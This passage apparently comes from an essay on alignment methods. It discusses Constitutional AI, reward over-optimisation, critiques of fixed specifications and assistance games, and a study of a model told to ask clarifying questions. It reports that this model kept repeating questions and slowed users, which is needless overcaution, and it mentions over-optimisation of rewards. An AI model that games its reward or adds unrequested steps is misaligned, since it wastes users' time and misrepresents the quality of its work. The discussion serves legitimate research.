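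Developers write principles for qualities that no program can check. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares replies according to a list of principles, and its judgments replace some of the human judgments used to train a reward model. Principles are easier to read and revise than a network's weights. But the model being trained still optimises a fixed reward, and the medical and science results in *Rubric Dropout* show that written criteria do not prevent over-optimisation.

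Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that a principle such as "be helpful and harmless" names two conflicting goals and leaves the model to resolve the conflict. He objects similarly to assistance games, which assume that a person's values form a utility function. He accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor, but argues that it becomes a safety problem for autonomous systems whose abilities outgrow it. The objection is stronger against a reward model that developers have stopped updating than against a machine that keeps learning from its user. But it does apply to the set of possible θ and the model of how people behave, which stay fixed throughout an assistance game.

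Developers can also give a model a written instruction to ask when a request is unclear. Wu and colleagues compared this approach with CollabLLM. The instructed model produced slightly better documents than the original model in simulation, but people took about 6 per cent longer with it, and one complained that it kept asking the same questions. The instruction gave the model no way to work out when an answer would be worth the user's time.
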